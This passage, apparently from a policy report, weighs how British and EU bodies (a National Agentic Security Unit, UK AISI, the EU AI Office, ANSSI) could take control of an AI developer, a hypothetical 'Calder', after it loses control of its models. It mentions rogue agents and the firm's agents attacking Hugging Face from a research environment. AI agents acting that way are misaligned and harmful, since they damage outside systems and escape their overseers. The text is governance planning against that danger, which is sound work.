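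The government has been more willing to spend than to legislate. Professional Security's *Budget comments* lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents. Of the bodies compared here, this unit has the job closest to the work needed in the first hours of a takeover. But at the same exchange rate, its funding is only $54 million, about half of what the cheapest takeover authority would cost for one year.

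Ministers are also strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, it will cover data centres and require companies to report serious attacks within 24 hours. As introduced in 2025, the bill would also let ministers give binding orders to the companies it covers when national security is at risk. A minister could use that power to order a data centre to disconnect Calder's machines without Calder's consent.

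The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised in October to "legislate wherever necessary". But Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, said his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI*. Narayan serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. For the reasons given earlier, a minister with a duty to promote the industry should not authorise a takeover.

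### The EU AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission and enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Developers have had to follow those rules since August 2025, but have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules applied. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026.

| AI Act | What the Commission may do | What a takeover would also need |
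|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Demand documents and information | Power to enter offices and search servers |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code | Custody of the weights and keys |
| Article 93 | Request that a developer reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Staff who can make these changes themselves |
| Article 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Control of the company's money and management |

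These are substantial powers over a company that wants to keep selling in Europe. But the developer has to carry out every measure itself, and if it refuses, the Commission's main response is a fine. A fine of three per cent of annual turnover is about 11 days' revenue. Before imposing one, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply, which would take longer than a weekend.

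The Act mainly covers models that developers place on the EU market, so it may not cover a research model that never leaves the company. That gap would also matter at Calder. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working in a research environment.

The Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office had more than 125 staff, and its initial budget was €46.5 million. Only some of them work on the safety of frontier models, while others promote European AI research and the use of AI by businesses. The Office therefore has less money for technical work than UK AISI, though it has far more legal power. It also both promotes and controls AI, a conflict that an AI authority should avoid.

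### Whether the EU could copy the SRB

EU lawmakers could probably create a resolution agency for AI. They based the SRB on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the single market and also underlies most of the AI Act. No single government can veto a law made under this article. The SRB law took about a year from proposal to adoption in 2014, when eurozone governments were under great pressure to act. The SRB then took another 18 months to gain its full powers.

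The Meroni doctrine would limit an EU agency's powers, but national security would be a bigger obstacle, because the treaties leave it to each country and the AI Act excludes it. An EU agency could defend taking over a developer to keep hospitals and banks running across several countries, but it would have a weaker case if the main aim were to keep a model away from foreign spies. France, for example, might reasonably insist that its own security services handle a French developer's model weights.

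Funding would be another difficulty. EU governments needed a separate treaty to pool their banks' payments into the Single Resolution Fund. An AI fund would have very few European contributors, so American companies would pay most of the levy, and the US government might treat it as a tariff.

The agency would also need someone to carry out its decisions. The SRB relies on national bank resolution authorities for this, and no EU country has an equivalent for AI developers. The national bodies that enforce the AI Act can order a product off the market, but they have no experience of running the company that makes it. The best candidates are cybersecurity agencies such as France's ANSSI and Germany's BSI, whose investigators can enter a damaged network and secure it. They would need help from model specialists and lawyers, and probably a court order to gain access to a developer that refused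 to cooperate.

### When the developer is in California

Suppose Calder has its headquarters, main computers and most of its staff in California. It has subsidiaries in London and Dublin and rents machines in data centres near both cities to serve European hospitals. British or EU officials could act against three things within their reach.

| Target | What officials would gain | What would remain out of reach |
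|---|---|---|
| The local subsidiary | Its bank accounts, office, staff and customer contracts | The parent's weights, keys and engineers |
| The local data centre | Power to disconnect machines and preserve evidence, and perhaps a running copy of the model | Training runs and agents in other countries |
| The local service | Power to restrict sales and customers' access | Calder's operations elsewhere |

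Taking over the subsidiary would probably achieve least. Silicon Valley Bank UK could survive without its American parent because British regulators had made it a separate bank with its own capital seven months before the parent failed. Calder's London subsidiary would more likely sell access to a model it doesn't own. Managers in California could cut off that access within minutes, leaving a British receiver with an office and customers it couldn't serve.

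The data centre is more promising. Officials could cut its connection to California and stop any suspect agents running there. To keep the hospital service running, they would need the keys and a complete copy, held in the data centre, of the model and the software around it. A company that owns only the building can't supply those, because the tenants control what runs on their machines. A copy without updates from the parent would also become less secure each week.

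The American government could also object. A repeat of June's export controls could make it illegal for Calder to help a British team run its model. Trump's intervention in September showed that he could influence even voluntary cooperation with an allied government.

A foreign takeover would therefore work much better if the United States took part. An American authority would take control of the parent, and the British and EU authorities would recognise its orders, secure the local machines and keep local hospitals connected. If there were no American authority to negotiate with, Britain and the EU could seek an agreement with Calder and make that agreement a condition of serving hospitals.

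That condition could require Calder to keep a clean, older version of its hospital model in Britain or the EU, with an independent trustee holding the keys. The service could then continue for a few weeks if the parent failed or a government cut it off. This would create another copy of the weights that someone could steal, so the rule should cover only essential services. Calder might also leave Britain if it decided the market was too small to justify complying, but it would be less likely to leave the EU.

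### Google DeepMind and Mistral

Google DeepMind has its headquarters and many of its leading researchers in London, but it belongs to Google, an American company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, too early for the National Security and Investment Act to apply to the sale. The British company, DeepMind Technologies, earns its money by selling research services to other parts of the group, according to its accounts. Google DeepMind's models and the chips that train them are in Google's data centres around the world, and engineers in California share the work.

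If a British authority took over DeepMind Technologies, it would gain a very talented workforce but might not get any models. Google could cut off the London staff's access to its systems and stop paying for research. The staff could still explain how a model works and, if Google supplied a copy, help test it. In a loss of control at Google, DeepMind would therefore be only partly a home developer, and the British government would still need American help.

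Mistral is a better test of what a European authority could do. The French company has its headquarters and much of its staff in Paris, and it has been building its own data centres in France and Sweden. A French court could give an authority control of the parent company, which owns the models and employs the people who built them. French defence law, as revised in 2023, already lets the government requisition goods and services by decree when activities essential to the country are under threat. The government could use that law to secure computers for a hospital, but the law would not by itself give officials the powers of Mistral's directors.

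Mistral has published the weights of many of its models, and an authority could not recall the copies however quickly it seized the company. A takeover would therefore achieve very little if the danger came from a published model. It would be worth doing in a bankruptcy, because the authority could protect unreleased models, stop training and keep the company's own services running.

### The most plausible body in each jurisdiction

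In Britain, the best choice is a new statutory authority built around the National Agentic Security Unit. The unit's job is already to respond to incidents, and taking it out of the ordinary government structure would give it some distance from ministers. UK AISI should stay separate and certify when a developer has lost control, and a Cabinet Office minister without a growth portfolio should authorise the takeover. The authority could borrow lawyers and managers from the Bank of England's Resolution Directorate.

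UK AISI would need perhaps twice the money in the Budget for its first year, a trained team on duty day and night, and the powers of a receiver. Parliament could supply those powers through the AI Safety and Security Bill that the business committee wants, modelling transfers on the Banking Act and the court's role on special administration. The bill would also have to give UK AISI a legal basis and a right to see developers' logs. In the meantime, ministers could use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to make data centres isolate dangerous machines, which would help even if the developer were American.

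The EU has too few home developers to justify a new agency of several hundred people. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, is a more plausible decision-maker. Because the Office is part of the Commission, EU lawmakers would not be delegating a policy decision to an agency, and no second institution would need to endorse the scheme. The AI Act's scientific panel, whose independent experts can already warn the AI Office about dangerous models, could certify the loss of control. ANSSI would then carry out a takeover in France alongside engineers from the AI Office.

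To take the role, the EU AI Office would have to hire engineers who can run a commercial AI service and keep its enforcement staff separate from those who promote the industry. EU lawmakers would have to amend the AI Act to cover dangerous internal models and to let the Commission order a takeover within hours. France and other countries with frontier developers would need laws allowing a national authority to replace directors, hold keys and run the company. Countries without a developer would still need powers over local data centres, because otherwise they could do little until French or US authorities acted.
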